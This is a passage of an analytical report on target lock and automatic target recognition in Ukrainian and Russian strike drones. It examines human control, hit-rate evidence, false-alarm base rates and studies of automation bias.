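If the link fails before the operator has approved a target, what happens next depends on how the developer programmed the drone. The Blaze interceptor destroys itself, but the newsletter Tech Wars describes interceptors that can attack instead. Their software locks on by itself once its confidence that it has found an enemy drone is high enough. The pilot can then start the attack, but if jamming cuts the connection, the attack starts automatically. Losing the link therefore has the same effect as the pilot's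 approval, even if the pilot never looked at the target. On a road, the same rule would send a drone at the first object that looked enough like a truck. The design is easier to defend for interceptors because, as Tech Wars observes, the sky is far less complex than the ground.

### Twenty seconds or eighty

When the pilot marks the rear truck, they also judge what is around it. That judgement goes out of date as the drone approaches. A drone flying at 25 m/s (90 km/h) reaches a parked truck 500 m away in 20 seconds, while a person walking at 1.5 m/s covers 30 m. From 2 km away, the drone takes 80 seconds and the person covers 120 m, enough to reach the truck from a house the pilot thought was empty.

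The wait is longer if a truck is driving away at 10 m/s (36 km/h), because the drone then gains only 15 m on it each second.

| Distance at lock | Time to a parked truck | Distance a person walks in that time | Time to a truck driving away | Distance that truck covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 m | 20 s | 30 m | 33 s | 330 m |
| 1 km | 40 s | 60 m | 67 s | 670 m |
| 2 km | 80 s | 120 m | 133 s | 1,330 m |

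When a pilot locks onto a moving truck on an open road from 2 km away, the drone may not reach it until the truck is more than a kilometre further on, in the middle of a village. The software is still following the right truck, but the pilot's decision to attack it on an open road no longer applies, and an image tracker does not check for this.

The operator also sees less detail at long range. On the same camera, a truck at 2 km fills about a sixteenth of the image area it fills at 500 m. Pavlov and Hunder write that Mex used his guidance system to attack "what appeared to be a Russian tank" 20 km away, but they don't report how far the drone was from the target when he marked it.

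Locking from farther away lengthens the time between the pilot's decision and the strike, but the pilot can keep control for part of that time. Suppose a pilot locks onto a truck at 2 km and the link lasts until the drone is 500 m away. The pilot can watch for 60 seconds and, if the system allows it, abort. Nobody can intervene in the last 20 seconds, but that would also be true if the pilot had locked at 500 m.

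A longer lock range reduces control more when jamming is strong. With the more powerful jammer described earlier, the link fails about 1.3 km from the truck. A pilot whose system locks only at 500 m loses the link before marking the target, so the attack fails. A system that locks at 2 km makes the attack possible. The pilot can mark the truck and watch for 28 seconds before the link fails, but nobody can stop the drone during the remaining 52 seconds, in which a person can walk 78 m.

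At its stated top speed of 350 km/h, the LITAVR would need about 42 seconds to close its 2 km on a drone flying away at 180 km/h. The operator's picture of the surroundings goes out of date more slowly at high altitude than it would near the ground, because no pedestrians can enter the drone's path, though the ground beneath the two drones keeps changing.

### Hidden targets and slipped locks

Suppose the rear truck drives under a row of trees. For a second or two, no part of the picture resembles it. The software might steer towards the place where it last detected the truck, or estimate where the truck should come out and search there. It might also return control to the pilot, who can use the video to mark the truck again if the link still works. Without the link, the drone does whatever the developer programmed for this situation.

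A lock can also slip while the target is in plain view. If the rear truck overtakes the front one, the two overlap in the picture, and the patch that the software follows may end up on the wrong truck. Software that follows only a patch can slip onto anything with a similar pattern, such as a bush or a shadow, and the drone then probably hits the ground.

Recognition makes some of these failures less likely, because software trained on trucks is unlikely to classify a bush as one. But it does little to tell two similar trucks apart, since both belong to the same class. It may therefore turn some harmless misses into hits on the wrong vehicle. If the front truck belongs to a farmer, hitting it is worse than missing, and someone reviewing footage from a reconnaissance drone might record it as a successful strike on a truck.

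No combat case of a lock slipping from the marked target to another object appears to be publicly documented. This is only weak evidence that slips are rare, because the drone destroys itself and a pilot who has lost the link gets no video of the last seconds. Hit rates don't show how often locks slip either, because they account for misses without identifying what those drones hit instead.

### Is a reacquired target still the pilot's choice?

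One expert interviewed by UNN described computer vision that automatically finds a target again after losing sight of it. If the truck the pilot chose disappears behind a tree and the software picks it up again a second later, the software is still carrying out the pilot's choice.

If the software instead accepts any truck that appears in roughly the right place, the pilot has specified only a location and a type of object, and the software chooses which truck the drone attacks. This is autonomous target selection with respect to that truck, even though a person marked a target at the start of the flight.

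Sari (2026), writing on autonomous weapons and international law, argues that target selection is a process in which people and systems progressively narrow a pool of candidates, not a single choice, and that definitions should look at how the operator and system divide that work. On this view, the commander who assigned the road had already excluded most trucks, and the pilot narrowed the remaining candidates to one. If the software then searches for any truck, it redoes the last step, which the pilot had finished. The earlier human decisions still limit the candidates, because the drone is still on the assigned road, but the front truck, which the pilot had ruled out, is a possible target again.

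Switching targets by mistake is not quite the same as switching by design. If the developer built the software to follow one particular truck and it confused that truck with another, the software failed to carry out the pilot's choice, much as an aimed shot can hit the wrong person. Nobody intended it to choose. If the developer built it to find a substitute when it loses the original target, choosing is one of its functions. The people at the roadside would see no difference, but the first case calls for better tracking, and the second calls for a decision about whether the drone should have that function at all.

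In practice, finding the same target again is hard to separate from finding a similar one. If a truck disappears behind a tree for one second, the truck that comes out is almost certainly the same one. If the software loses sight of it for twenty seconds in a village with several trucks, it can do little more than look for something similar. The developer decides how long the software keeps looking and how close a match it accepts, and those decisions determine how far the pilot's choice still controls what the drone attacks after an interruption. A drone that stops looking sooner will miss more often, so a developer competing on hit rates has a reason to let it keep looking.

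UNN's expert also described a drone that the operator guides only to the general area, where it searches for and identifies the target by itself after losing contact. This goes beyond target lock, because the pilot hasn't marked a target for the software to reacquire. The expert warned that an error during a long autonomous flight could endanger civilians or friendly troops. A drone that can continue without commands can't necessarily find and identify a target by itself. Centrum.cz's *Rušička nemusí dron zastavit. Česká armáda zkoušela navedení podle obrazu* makes this distinction about image-guided drones at a Czech army exercise in autumn 2026, where the operator still chose the target.

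### Fire-and-forget missiles

Scroll.media's *Vyriy and The Fourth Law Launch Mass Production of Autonomous Drones* reports that the makers of the TFL-1 say it works on a "fire-and-forget" principle. The term comes from missiles that need no guidance from the operator after launch. Since the 1970s, pilots using television-guided versions of the Maverick, an American air-launched missile, have been able to lock the missile's camera onto a target, fire and turn away. The Javelin, an American anti-tank missile from the 1990s, lets a soldier on the ground do the same with a heat-sensing camera. The technique of following an image that a person has marked is therefore about half a century old, but FPV drones have made it cheap enough to put on weapons that armies use by the hundred thousand.

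A missile leaves much less time for things to change. At an average of 150 m/s it covers 2 km in about 13 seconds, in which a person walks 20 m. The drone takes 80 seconds, long enough for a person to walk 120 m. But the soldier with the Javelin may have to decide from 2 km away, while a drone pilot can fly up and look at the truck from 500 m before marking it. The soldier also can't call the missile back, whereas a drone pilot may be able to abort if the link holds and the system allows it. Some missiles also allow this, including certain versions of the Israeli Spike, which trail a fibre-optic cable so that the operator can watch through the missile's camera and change the target in flight.

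The order of events also affects the pressure on the person who decides. A Javelin crew locks on before launch, and a soldier who isn't sure what the vehicle is can leave the missile in its tube. The drone pilot decides after launch, while the battery drains and the video is perhaps starting to break up. A pilot who waits for a better look may lose the drone, and so has a reason to mark the truck early, while it is still small and indistinct on the screen.

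## How widely target lock is used and how often it hits

Russian forces appear to have used target lock first. They introduced it on the Lancet loitering munition in mid to late 2023, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025). On 6 January 2024 a Ukrainian military analyst reported intercepting video from a Russian FPV drone that could also acquire targets automatically. In March, Serhii Sternenko, a volunteer who raises money for drones, published similar footage from two Ukrainian mechanised brigades. Euromaidan Press's *Ukraine begins using FPV drones with post-target-lock autonomous homing* describes a drone that locks onto its target and hits it even after Russian jamming cuts the link to its operator.

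### From a fundraising campaign to mass production

Sternenko said the technology still needed work. He launched a campaign to raise 50 million hryvnias ($1.2 million) to buy more than 1,300 of these drones, and expected the government to take over buying them once the technology matured.

In 2024, Ukrainian forces began buying 10,000 "AI-enhanced" drones, according to CSIS, equal to about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones Ukraine built that year. Fewer than 10,000 may have had target lock, because CSIS links the purchase to automatic target recognition and doesn't break it down by function.

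During 2025, target lock became a standard feature on some drones. The 58th Motorised Infantry Brigade started flying drones with the TFL-1 guidance module in March, its commander said in Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian developer of AI systems for FPV drones attracts funding* (2025). Litnarovych's *Ukraine Just Put AI Into Its FPV Drones* reports that in September the manufacturer Vyriy announced that an upgraded version of its Vyriy-10, one of the most common drones at the front, would come with the module. By November, about 20 brigades were using the TFL-1, Velhan reports, and Pavlov and Hunder wrote that Ukraine had introduced dozens of such systems, some of them on thousands of drones.

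Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company The Fourth Law makes the TFL-1, said in September 2025 that most front-line drones would probably have similar systems within six to nine months, according to Ukraine's Arms Monitor. That period ended in June 2026, but no published data appears to confirm his prediction. In August 2026, Dmytro Zhluktenko, the analyst with the 413th unmanned systems regiment, said that many Ukrainian drones use target lock, according to UNIAN. Ukraine makes millions of drones a year, so "many" could still be a small minority.

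In the latest official figure, from September 2026, the Defence Ministry and Brave1, the government's defence technology accelerator, said that AI-guided drone strikes had increased tenfold since the start of the year, according to Defense Daily's *Ukrainian AI-Enabled Drone Strikes Have Jumped 10-Fold This Year, MoD Says*. A tenfold rise means little without the starting figure, which could be a few hundred strikes or many thousands. Part of the rise reflects the growth of drone warfare in general. The ministry's count of targets hit by all drones rose about 2.4 times between January and October, which suggests that the AI-guided share grew perhaps fourfold. The increase doesn't show that the guidance became more accurate, because ten times as many launches at the same accuracy would produce the same result.

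### Hornet and the roads behind the front

Axe (2026) writes in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* that FPV quadcopters were the first drones to get AI targeting on a large scale, in 2025. In spring 2026, winged "middle-strike" drones with the same kind of guidance began attacking Russian supply convoys up to about 240 km behind the front. Ukraine makes tens of thousands of these a year, compared with millions of FPV drones, but Axe thinks they may matter more to the outcome of the war.

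The best known is the Hornet, which has a wingspan of over 2.2 m, weighs about 15 kg at take-off and cruises at 100 to 120 km/h. UNIAN says Perennial Autonomy makes it, while Euromaidan Press says the maker is Swift Beat, an American company in former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt's defence group. Nobody outside the programme seems to know how many Hornets Ukraine has, but Euromaidan Press' *So many Ukrainian AI drones are hunting Russian trucks* (2026) reports that there are enough for them to cross paths over Russian supply routes and film one another.

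The French broadcaster France 24 examined 13 strike videos posted by Ukrainian units and placed nine of the strikes more than 80 km from the front, according to Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*. At cruising speed, a Hornet needs at least 40 minutes to fly that far. Zhluktenko says target lock lets the drone finish the attack when a steep dive breaks its Starlink connection. George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War says the Hornet can also pick out a truck by itself, which would make it more than a target-lock weapon.

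Euromaidan Press reports that Russian-language military channels have acknowledged systematic losses from Hornet strikes. An admission by the side suffering the losses is better evidence than the attackers' videos, although this one was reported by a Ukrainian outlet. The outlet also says Russia has reverse-engineered the Hornet's hardware but not its software.

### What is known about Russian use

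Target lock on the Lancet did not always work. According to the Institute for the Study of War, footage published in late January 2024 showed a Lancet-3 lock onto an armoured vehicle, then swerve at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. Other footage showed Lancets hitting artillery and rocket launchers, but none of it showed them attacking camouflaged targets.

Russian developers later put similar software on a cheaper weapon, the Tyuvik, a light attack drone that homes in on a target its operator has chosen. They first showed it in June 2024 and announced serial production in May 2025. That same month, a Ukrainian specialist described another Russian drone that flies in groups of up to six and reportedly can strike without human approval, which is a different function from target lock.

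Russian developers were working on fibre-optic drones in parallel. The Institute thinks this was probably to avoid waiting for image-based guidance to mature. Pavlov and Hunder confirm that Russia has also deployed target lock, but no count of Russian launches or hits with it appears to be public, so the hit rates below all come from the Ukrainian side.

### Scepticism in 2025, praise in 2026

On 2 June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War concluded that neither army was using AI drones at scale. It was referring partly to more ambitious drones that would select targets themselves and coordinate with one another. The Institute treated target lock as a more limited technology.

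The Institute also doubted target lock itself. It cited a Ukrainian drone manufacturer who, after testing the technology for almost two years, called it "raw" and said it worked "mediocrely" on the tactical drones used along the front. Crews had trouble getting quadcopters close enough to a target to lock on. The drones followed moving targets poorly, and FPV cameras couldn't recognise a target at 500 m. The manufacturer said terminal guidance worked normally on winged drones that fly longer distances, which fits the success of middle-strike drones a year later.

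Operators have since sounded much more satisfied. Zhluktenko called target lock "very useful" in August 2026. Mex, the pilot who attacked an apparent Russian tank from 20 km away in 2025, told Reuters that "without the additional guidance, we simply could not hit it." Mykyta Rozhkov of Frontline Robotics, which makes and sells drones, told Business Insider that many Ukrainian drones can fly autonomously to targets that operators have designated. Axe makes the strongest claim, that AI guidance has "largely solved" the jamming problem.

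Zhluktenko and Mex have used these weapons or studied their use, so their accounts are good evidence that target lock works in combat and that crews want it. The accounts don't reliably show how often it works, because people remember strikes that would have been impossible without it more readily than drones that missed. Zhluktenko's account is also partly consistent with the 2025 assessment, since he says that all the systems now deployed still keep a human in the loop to a considerable degree.

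A trial that Brave1 and the Defence Ministry announced in September 2026 is more informative. Quadcopters and similar drones had to fly 2 km, lock onto a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from more than 500 m away, and hit it while the pilot kept both hands off the controls. Each of the seven companies had up to three attempts and needed two hits to pass. RBC-Ukraine reported that six passed. If every module had a 50% chance of hitting on each attempt, six or more companies would pass only about one time in 16, so these modules probably hit more than half the time.

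The trial covered following a moving target and locking on from 500 m, two tasks that the manufacturer had said FPV drones did badly in 2025. It is less clear whether crews can now get a quadcopter close enough to lock on in combat. In summer 2024 another Ukrainian manufacturer said that Russian jammers along the front line made it hard to keep the link to a drone after launch.

### The hit rates

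*I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025) gives the most detailed record of manual flying. Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, volunteered for six months in 2024 and 2025 on a Ukrainian FPV crew in the Donbas and kept statistics on its flights. The other figures come from interviews, tests and a pilot's early experience with the TFL-1.

| Figure | Who counted | Flights | What counted as a hit | Result |
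|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS, manual flying | Front-line operators, in interviews | Not given | Not defined | 10–15% for most missions, 30–50% for highly skilled operators |
| CSIS, with and without guidance | Interviewees from military organisations and companies | Not given | Impact within a "reasonable radius" | 70–80% with guidance, 10–20% without |
| Jajcay, manual flying | A member of the crew | Six months of sorties, number not given | The drone reached the right target and its charge detonated | 43% |
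| Velhan, TFL-1 tests | Not named | 10 | The drone hit the designated target | 10 out of 10 |
| Velhan, TFL-1 in combat | A pilot in the Nemesis brigade | First 20 strikes | "Successful", not defined | About half |
| RBC-Ukraine, 2026 trial | Brave1 and the Defence Ministry | Up to 3 for each of 7 companies | A hit on a moving vehicle without pilot input | 6 companies hit at least twice |

The hit rate for Jajcay's crew depends heavily on what counts as a hit and which missions are included. In about 10 per cent of sorties, the drone hit its target but the charge didn't explode. Counting those sorties as hits would raise the rate from 43 to about 53 per cent. Including missions that the crew turned down because of weather, faults or jamming would instead lower it to between 20 and 30 per cent.

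The rise from 10–20 to 70–80 per cent that CSIS reported is the figure other writers repeat most readily. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* cited it in April 2026 as an example of AI's "measurable" impact, but it is an estimate from interviews. CSIS notes that interviewees from different military organisations and companies agreed on it, so the belief is widely shared, but they may have formed it separately or heard the same numbers from one another.

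The gain from guidance also depends heavily on how often manual drones hit. CSIS says that guidance makes a strike three to four times more likely to succeed, which is right if manual drones hit 20 per cent of the time. If they hit 10 per cent of the time, the gain is seven- or eightfold. At the 30 to 50 per cent that CSIS gives for highly skilled operators, guidance makes a strike only about 1.4 to 2.7 times more likely to succeed.

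Jajcay's breakdown of failures can be used to estimate the most that target lock could have helped his crew. Enemy jamming brought down 31 per cent of its sorties. If target lock had saved all of these, and their charges had failed as often as on other flights, the hit rate would have risen from 43 to about 68 per cent. Duds, enemy jamming, and interference from other drones and Ukrainian jammers explain all but about 10 per cent of the crew's failures. If target lock had saved those remaining flights too, the hit rate would have reached about 76 per cent.

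So CSIS's figure of 70 to 80 per cent is just about possible for a crew like this one at best, and the gain would be less than twofold. The real gain would have been smaller, because jamming must have cut some links before the pilot found the target.

All of the first ten test launches with the TFL-1 module hit, including some at targets in places where terrain blocks the radio signal. In combat, about half of the first 20 strikes succeeded. Both samples are small. A module that hit 75 per cent of the time would still hit ten out of ten about one time in 18, and ten hits in 20 could come from a true rate anywhere from roughly 30 to 70 per cent. The combat result is barely better than Jajcay's 43 per cent for manual flying. That could mean the module added little, or that the brigade used it on targets manual drones couldn't have reached, as Mex did with his tank.

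### What could inflate the gains

The Fourth Law, a developer, has claimed that its module makes FPV missions two to five times as successful, according to Defence Connect's *The Fourth Law announces successful results*. A fivefold gain requires that manual drones hit no more than 20 per cent of the time. Even a 2.4-fold gain would be impossible for Jajcay's crew, because it would put their hit rate above 100 per cent of flights.

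A unit that launches 100 drones and hits with 40 has little reason to post videos of the other 60. The 13 Hornet videos that France 24 examined are useful evidence of where the drone can strike, but not of how many Hornets missed or never arrived.

Some drones are sent against easy targets. The vast majority of sorties by Jajcay's crew were against targets that another weapon, usually a mortar or a bomber drone, had already hit, and a damaged vehicle is less likely to drive off. Ukraine said that some drones in its Spiderweb operation of June 2025 used AI to carry on after losing the signal. It says the operation struck 41 Russian aircraft at their bases. Parked aircraft are much easier to recognise and follow than a truck on a tree-lined road.

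The Hornet also benefits from flying where defences are thin. In The War Zone's *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines*, a spokesperson for the units making these strikes says Russia concentrates its defences within about 50 km of the front and can't protect everything out to 300 km. A high hit rate far behind the front would therefore be due partly to the choice of roads and partly to the quality of the software.

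Commanders may give new equipment to their best pilots. Suppose skilled pilots hit 50 per cent of the time and the rest 15 per cent, figures within CSIS's ranges for manual flying. If only the skilled pilots get target-lock modules, drones with the modules will hit more than three times as often as drones without them, even if the modules do not improve accuracy.

Armies have good reason to keep buying target lock even if they expect only a modest improvement, so their purchases aren't evidence of a threefold gain either. Jajcay puts the materials for one sortie at about $500, and a TFL-1 module costs $50 to $100. For a crew that hits 43 per cent of the time, the module pays for itself once the hit rate reaches 47 to 52 per cent, because each hit then costs no more than before.

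### What a fair comparison would record

A fair comparison would have the same crews fly the same type of drone with and without target lock. Each crew would accept a mission before a random draw decided which version it flew. Otherwise pilots would save target lock for the missions where they expected it to help most.

The record would include every launch and every mission the crew declined. For each flight, it would give the type of target, whether the target was moving, whether another weapon had already hit it, the weather and any jamming. It would also show when the pilot locked on and when the link failed, since target lock can only affect flights where the pilot used it. Someone outside the crew and the manufacturer would judge the result from a reconnaissance drone's video, and note separately whether the attack drone reached the target and whether its charge exploded.

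A trial to test this wouldn't need to be very large, so the obstacle is record-keeping rather than the supply of flights. By the usual statistical standards, about a dozen flights of each kind would probably be enough to confirm a jump from 15 to 75 per cent, while a rise from 43 to 60 per cent would take about 135 of each.

The record would be relevant to human control only if it also showed which object the pilot marked and which one the drone hit. Defence Matters notes that the companies behind the TFL-1 drones have not published false-lock rates.

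## Automatic target recognition: the software proposes, the operator approves

With target lock, the operator finds the target before the software does anything. With automatic target recognition, the software helps with the search by drawing boxes on the video around possible targets, and the operator picks one or ignores them all. The operator still approves every attack, but often on a target that the software detected first. Human control then depends on whether the operator can recognise a bad suggestion in the time available.

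### Detection, classification and tracking

CSIS divides automatic target recognition into three steps. *Detection* finds the parts of the picture that contain something of interest. *Classification* labels each part, for example as "truck" or "person". *Tracking* then follows the same object from frame to frame, as in target lock.

The software learns to label objects from images in which people have already boxed and labeled them. When it processes a new frame, it gives each promising area a score for each label, perhaps 0.8 for "truck" and 0.1 for "car". The "truck" score reflects how closely the area resembles the trucks in the training images, and doesn't indicate how likely the truck is to belong to the enemy.

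The software draws a box only if the score passes a threshold. A high threshold prevents many false boxes around things like haystacks and sheds, but it also misses some real trucks. Before the drone takes off, the developer usually has to decide which error matters more. Tracking can filter out a false box that appears in a single frame, but it can also keep a wrong label on a tractor for the whole approach.

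### From searching to choosing

Volunteer engineers from the Ukrainian group Wild Hornets showed an early version of such a display in April 2024. In their video, described in Euromaidan Press' *They evolve*, the software highlights people's silhouettes in green, and the one the operator selects with a button on the remote control turns red. OSINTukraine's *Ukrainian one-way attack drones adopt AI-assisted targeting while keeping humans in control* (2025) reports that by late 2025 the German newspaper Bild, which had analysed strike videos from the Azov corps near Pokrovsk, thought automatic detection was becoming routine. The corps chose which videos to publish, so they are weak evidence about other units.

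Without the boxes, a pilot scans the whole picture and looks harder at anything odd, such as wheel tracks that end at a hedge. With the boxes, the pilot looks first at what the software has marked, which helps someone who has been staring at grainy video for ten hours. One speaker in Radio Svoboda's *Знайшов – уразив* (2026) was delighted that the AI can put a square on a target a kilometre away that the person can't see. But a pilot who can't see the target can't check whether the square is right, and needs to fly closer before approving the attack.

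The operator can judge a proposal only while the video link works, so the software must recognise the target before the link fails. Suppose a drone is flying at 25 m/s towards a truck whose jammer cuts the link at 500 m. If the software recognises the truck at 800 m, the operator has 12 seconds to look at the box, decide and press the button. If it recognises the truck only at 150 m, the proposal comes 14 seconds after the link has failed, too late for the operator to approve it.

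### ZIR and the Bumblebee

In November 2024, the Ukrainian company ZIR System presented a recognition module about the size of a bar of soap, which has its own camera and computer and fits most kinds of strike drone. The company claims that the software recognises targets at 150 to 800 m, depending on their type, and can find equipment hidden in woodland (Euromaidan Press, *Ukrainian drones get smarter with AI system capable of recognizing seven types*, 2024). Despite its title, the article lists eight types: infantry, cars, minivans, trucks, air defence systems, artillery, armoured vehicles and tanks. The developers' figures don't include an error rate.

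Sources differ on whether the operator or the software chooses the target. Euromaidan Press writes that the software tracks several targets and lets the operator select one. In Online.ua's *A company from Ukraine presented AI for controlling combat drones*, the developers say the software can track several targets and choose the priority one itself. Diakonov (2024), in *Ukrainian company develops AI for UAVs that automatically detects and strikes targets*, also describes a system that identifies enemy objects and homes in on them on its own. According to CSIS, the company is aiming for full autonomy, in which a crew would upload a mission to find and destroy targets within a set zone and the drone would need no further communication.

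CSIS also judged that the recognition software then in use in Ukraine was limited to basic recognition and tracking and did not yet make recommendations on board. ZIR's developers may therefore have been advertising an ability that crews weren't relying on. But the software needed to recommend a target differs little from the software needed to choose one. A program that can rank three trucks and highlight the most important can also select it, so the important difference is whether the drone waits for the operator's approval.

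The Bumblebee is a quadcopter from Eric Schmidt's group, which also makes the Hornet. The group has been called Project Eagle, Swift Beat and now Perennial Autonomy, which probably explains why sources disagree about who makes the Hornet. *Tens of thousands of Perennial Autonomy's Bumblebee V1 UAVs in Ukraine* (Rozouvan, 2026) attributes the number in its title to a source close to the company.

Ukrainian pilots said in The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) that the Bumblebee's software lays bright green squares over soldiers, bunkers, vehicles and other drones, often before the pilots can spot them. Mark, a platoon commander in the Khartiia unit of Ukraine's National Guard, said in 24 Kanal's *Роботи-вбивці* (2026) that the pilot can press a button to accept a square, and the drone then flies to that target. The pilot can also ignore the squares, mark something else with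 a mouse and flip a switch. This lets the pilot attack something the software missed.

Rozouvan's source said that the company built the Bumblebee "to not be fully autonomous" and does not support fully autonomous target selection. A source close to a manufacturer has an obvious reason to say this, but Mark's account of the controls agrees with it, as do the Ukrainians who told the Times that a person has to designate the target. 24 Kanal, however, writes that the drone brings a target "to destruction" both with and without a pilot, and LB.ua repeated this in October 2026. Both outlets may mean only the end of the flight. In an attack on a warehouse at Borysivka that the Times describes, the pilot and his navigator agreed on the building, the pilot flipped the switch, and the Bumblebee hit the wall even though it lost its connection on the way down. There is good evidence that crews choose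 the Bumblebee's targets in ordinary use, but these accounts do not rule out that different software could make the same drone attack the first green square.

In its pamphlet, the manufacturer claims a direct-hit rate of over 70 per cent. That figure measures how often the drone reached its target, so it doesn't show how often a green square marked the right object.

### Recognising a truck and identifying a target

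Mark said that a green square means the drone has recognised enemy infantry or equipment. Usually the software has recognised only a person or a vehicle, and the crew concludes that it is an enemy target because the drone is flying over Russian-held ground. Software can learn to tell some Russian vehicles from Ukrainian ones if the models or markings differ clearly. But both armies drive many of the same Soviet-designed tanks and trucks, and soldiers in similar clothing are hard to tell apart from above.

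ZIR's list of classes includes civilian cars, according to CSIS. Soldiers at the front often travel in ordinary cars and vans, so software that left these out would miss many real targets. But software that includes them will also put a box around a car carrying a family to the next village. Attacking that car would be wrong even though the software labeled it correctly.

The New York Times reports that a Bumblebee flown by a Khartiia crew in summer 2025 hit a Russian military van of the type known as a *bukhanka*, or "loaf". Russian soldiers use these vans heavily, but farmers, postal workers and ambulance crews use them too, so a van's shape alone does not show whether it is military. The Times gives no reason to think that the crew was mistaken, and the crew presumably had other grounds, such as the road, the time of day or earlier reconnaissance.

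The laws of war protect soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight, so whether a soldier may lawfully be attacked can depend on a gesture. A man lying still beside a road may be hiding, sleeping or bleeding, but the software labels him "infantry" either way. CSIS quotes a captured Russian soldier who had seen only drones on the battlefield until he surrendered. A soldier in his position may have nobody to surrender to except the person watching through the drone's camera. If that person is mainly checking whether the green square contains a soldier, they will confirm that it does, even if the soldier is surrendering.

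An operator can check the software's label at a glance, but working out whose vehicle it is, what the people are doing and who is nearby can take much longer. With 12 seconds to decide, an operator could easily check only the label and feel that they had checked the rest too.

### Why half the proposals can be wrong

Even if wrong labels were the operator's only concern, software with high accuracy could still produce many of them. Suppose 200 vehicles use a road in a day, and 10 of them are military. If the software flags 95 per cent of the military vehicles and mistakenly flags 5 per cent of the civilian ones, about half of the vehicles it flags will be civilian.

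- Correct proposals: 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 on average.
- False alarms: 0.05 × 190 = 9.5 on average.

Half of the boxes that the operator sees are on civilian vehicles. The software is wrong about only one civilian vehicle in 20, but there are 19 times as many civilian vehicles as military ones. The same software gives very different results on other roads:

| Military vehicles among 200 | Correct proposals | False alarms | Share of proposals that are correct |
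|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.9 | 9.9 | 16% |
| 10 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 50% |
| 50 | 47.5 | 7.5 | 86% |
| 100 | 95 | 5 | 95% |

On a track just behind the front, from which civilians fled long ago, nearly every box the software draws may be around a military vehicle. A crew that learns to trust the software there could then use it on a road 100 km further back. The software would perform exactly as before, but most of its proposals might be wrong because more civilians live and drive there. This matters more as drones with recognition software reach further behind the front.

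The operator is meant to reject the software's false alarms. If operators in the 10-vehicle case accept every correct proposal and reject nine out of ten false ones, they attack about one civilian vehicle for every ten military ones. If they reject only half of the false proposals, they attack about one civilian vehicle for every two military ones.

Real figures for such a calculation are hard to find. The Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Smart weapons* reports that the Avengers software detects 70 per cent of the enemy equipment in video streams on the army's Delta system, taking 2.2 seconds for each item. Avengers is a platform for analysing video, and a small computer on an FPV drone may do worse. The calculation also needs the number of false alarms, which can't be worked out from the detection rate. Software could find 70 per cent of enemy vehicles with hardly any false alarms or with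 hundreds.

### Weather, decoys and old training data

CSIS reports that recognition software works well in controlled conditions and less well in battle. Fog, rain, snow and darkness hide the details that distinguish one class of object from another, and towns are difficult because so many objects overlap. The first Bumblebees had no night cameras, so crews could fly them only by day. Technicians who work with such weapons told the Times that the weapons tend to be brittle and less accurate than those under skilled human control.

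Both armies use decoys, such as inflatable tanks and dummy guns. CSIS lists these among the most pressing problems for recognition software, but also says that AI can expose decoys by detecting differences that people miss. It gives no test results for either claim. Decoys fool operators as well as software, so an operator's approval doesn't prevent this error as reliably as it might when the software marks a tractor as a target. Hitting a decoy is usually less serious for the people on the ground, though, because a drone that hits an inflatable tank in an empty field only wastes its charge.

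The software can also miss or misidentify objects in scenes unlike its training images. If developers collected those images in summer, a truck under snow may score too low to get a box. Farm machinery missing from the images may score high as artillery. The Institute for the Study of War noted in June 2025 that people still have to modify and retrain such models for new or complex environments. Armies also alter their vehicles, so unchanged software can become less accurate within months.

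Recognition software improves with more training data, and Ukraine has a lot of it. The ministry says its training platform holds 5 million labelled battlefield frames, and that a separate collection covers different weather, times of day and types of camera. For civilians, the content of the frames matters more than the number. CSIS writes that ZIR trained its software on open-source data. Published combat footage mostly shows military vehicles, because soldiers film those, and software trained on thousands of images of army trucks and few of delivery vans may be poor at telling the two apart.

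### Whether people catch wrong proposals

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tested something close to the operator's decision in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. More than 500 people, in a laboratory or online, played a drone operator. They saw a series of images for less than a second each, marked with symbols showing whether each was an enemy. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember whether it was an enemy. A robot agreed or disagreed with the answer, and the participant could change it before deciding whether to fire.

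The robot's advice was random, but participants changed their minds about two-thirds of the time when it contradicted their first answer. Their accuracy fell from roughly 70 per cent on first answers to about 50 per cent on final answers.

Experienced people are less likely to accept a wrong suggestion from software, but they still often do. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess breast scans alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, all groups gave the correct assessment about 80 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced radiologists were correct in only 20 per cent of cases and the most experienced in 46 per cent. The radiologists also didn't have to work under enemy fire or jamming, which drone operators can face.

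Teaching people about AI doesn't seem to solve the problem either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors who had taken a course on using AI six written cases to work through in 75 minutes. Half received correct advice from a chatbot, and the other half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. The first group scored about 85 per cent on average and the second about 73.

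Highlighting can also make people overlook things that have no box around them. In *Target Cuing in Visual Search* (1999), Yeh, Wickens and Seagull asked people to find military targets in a landscape while a display highlighted some of them. The cues helped people find the targets they expected, but drew attention away from unexpected ones elsewhere in the scene. A drone operator looking at a highlighted truck might similarly miss an ambulance next to it.

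### How far the results apply to drone crews

The two-thirds figure shouldn't be applied directly to Ukraine. Participants in the robot experiment were relying on memories of images they had barely seen, which would make anyone unsure, whereas a pilot can usually keep looking at the truck. The robot also argued aloud for its answer, while targeting software just displays a green square. The studies of doctors involved real experts, but they were making slow decisions about a different kind of image. None of the four experiments varied how long people had to decide, so they can't show how much worse a pilot does with 12 seconds than with a minute.

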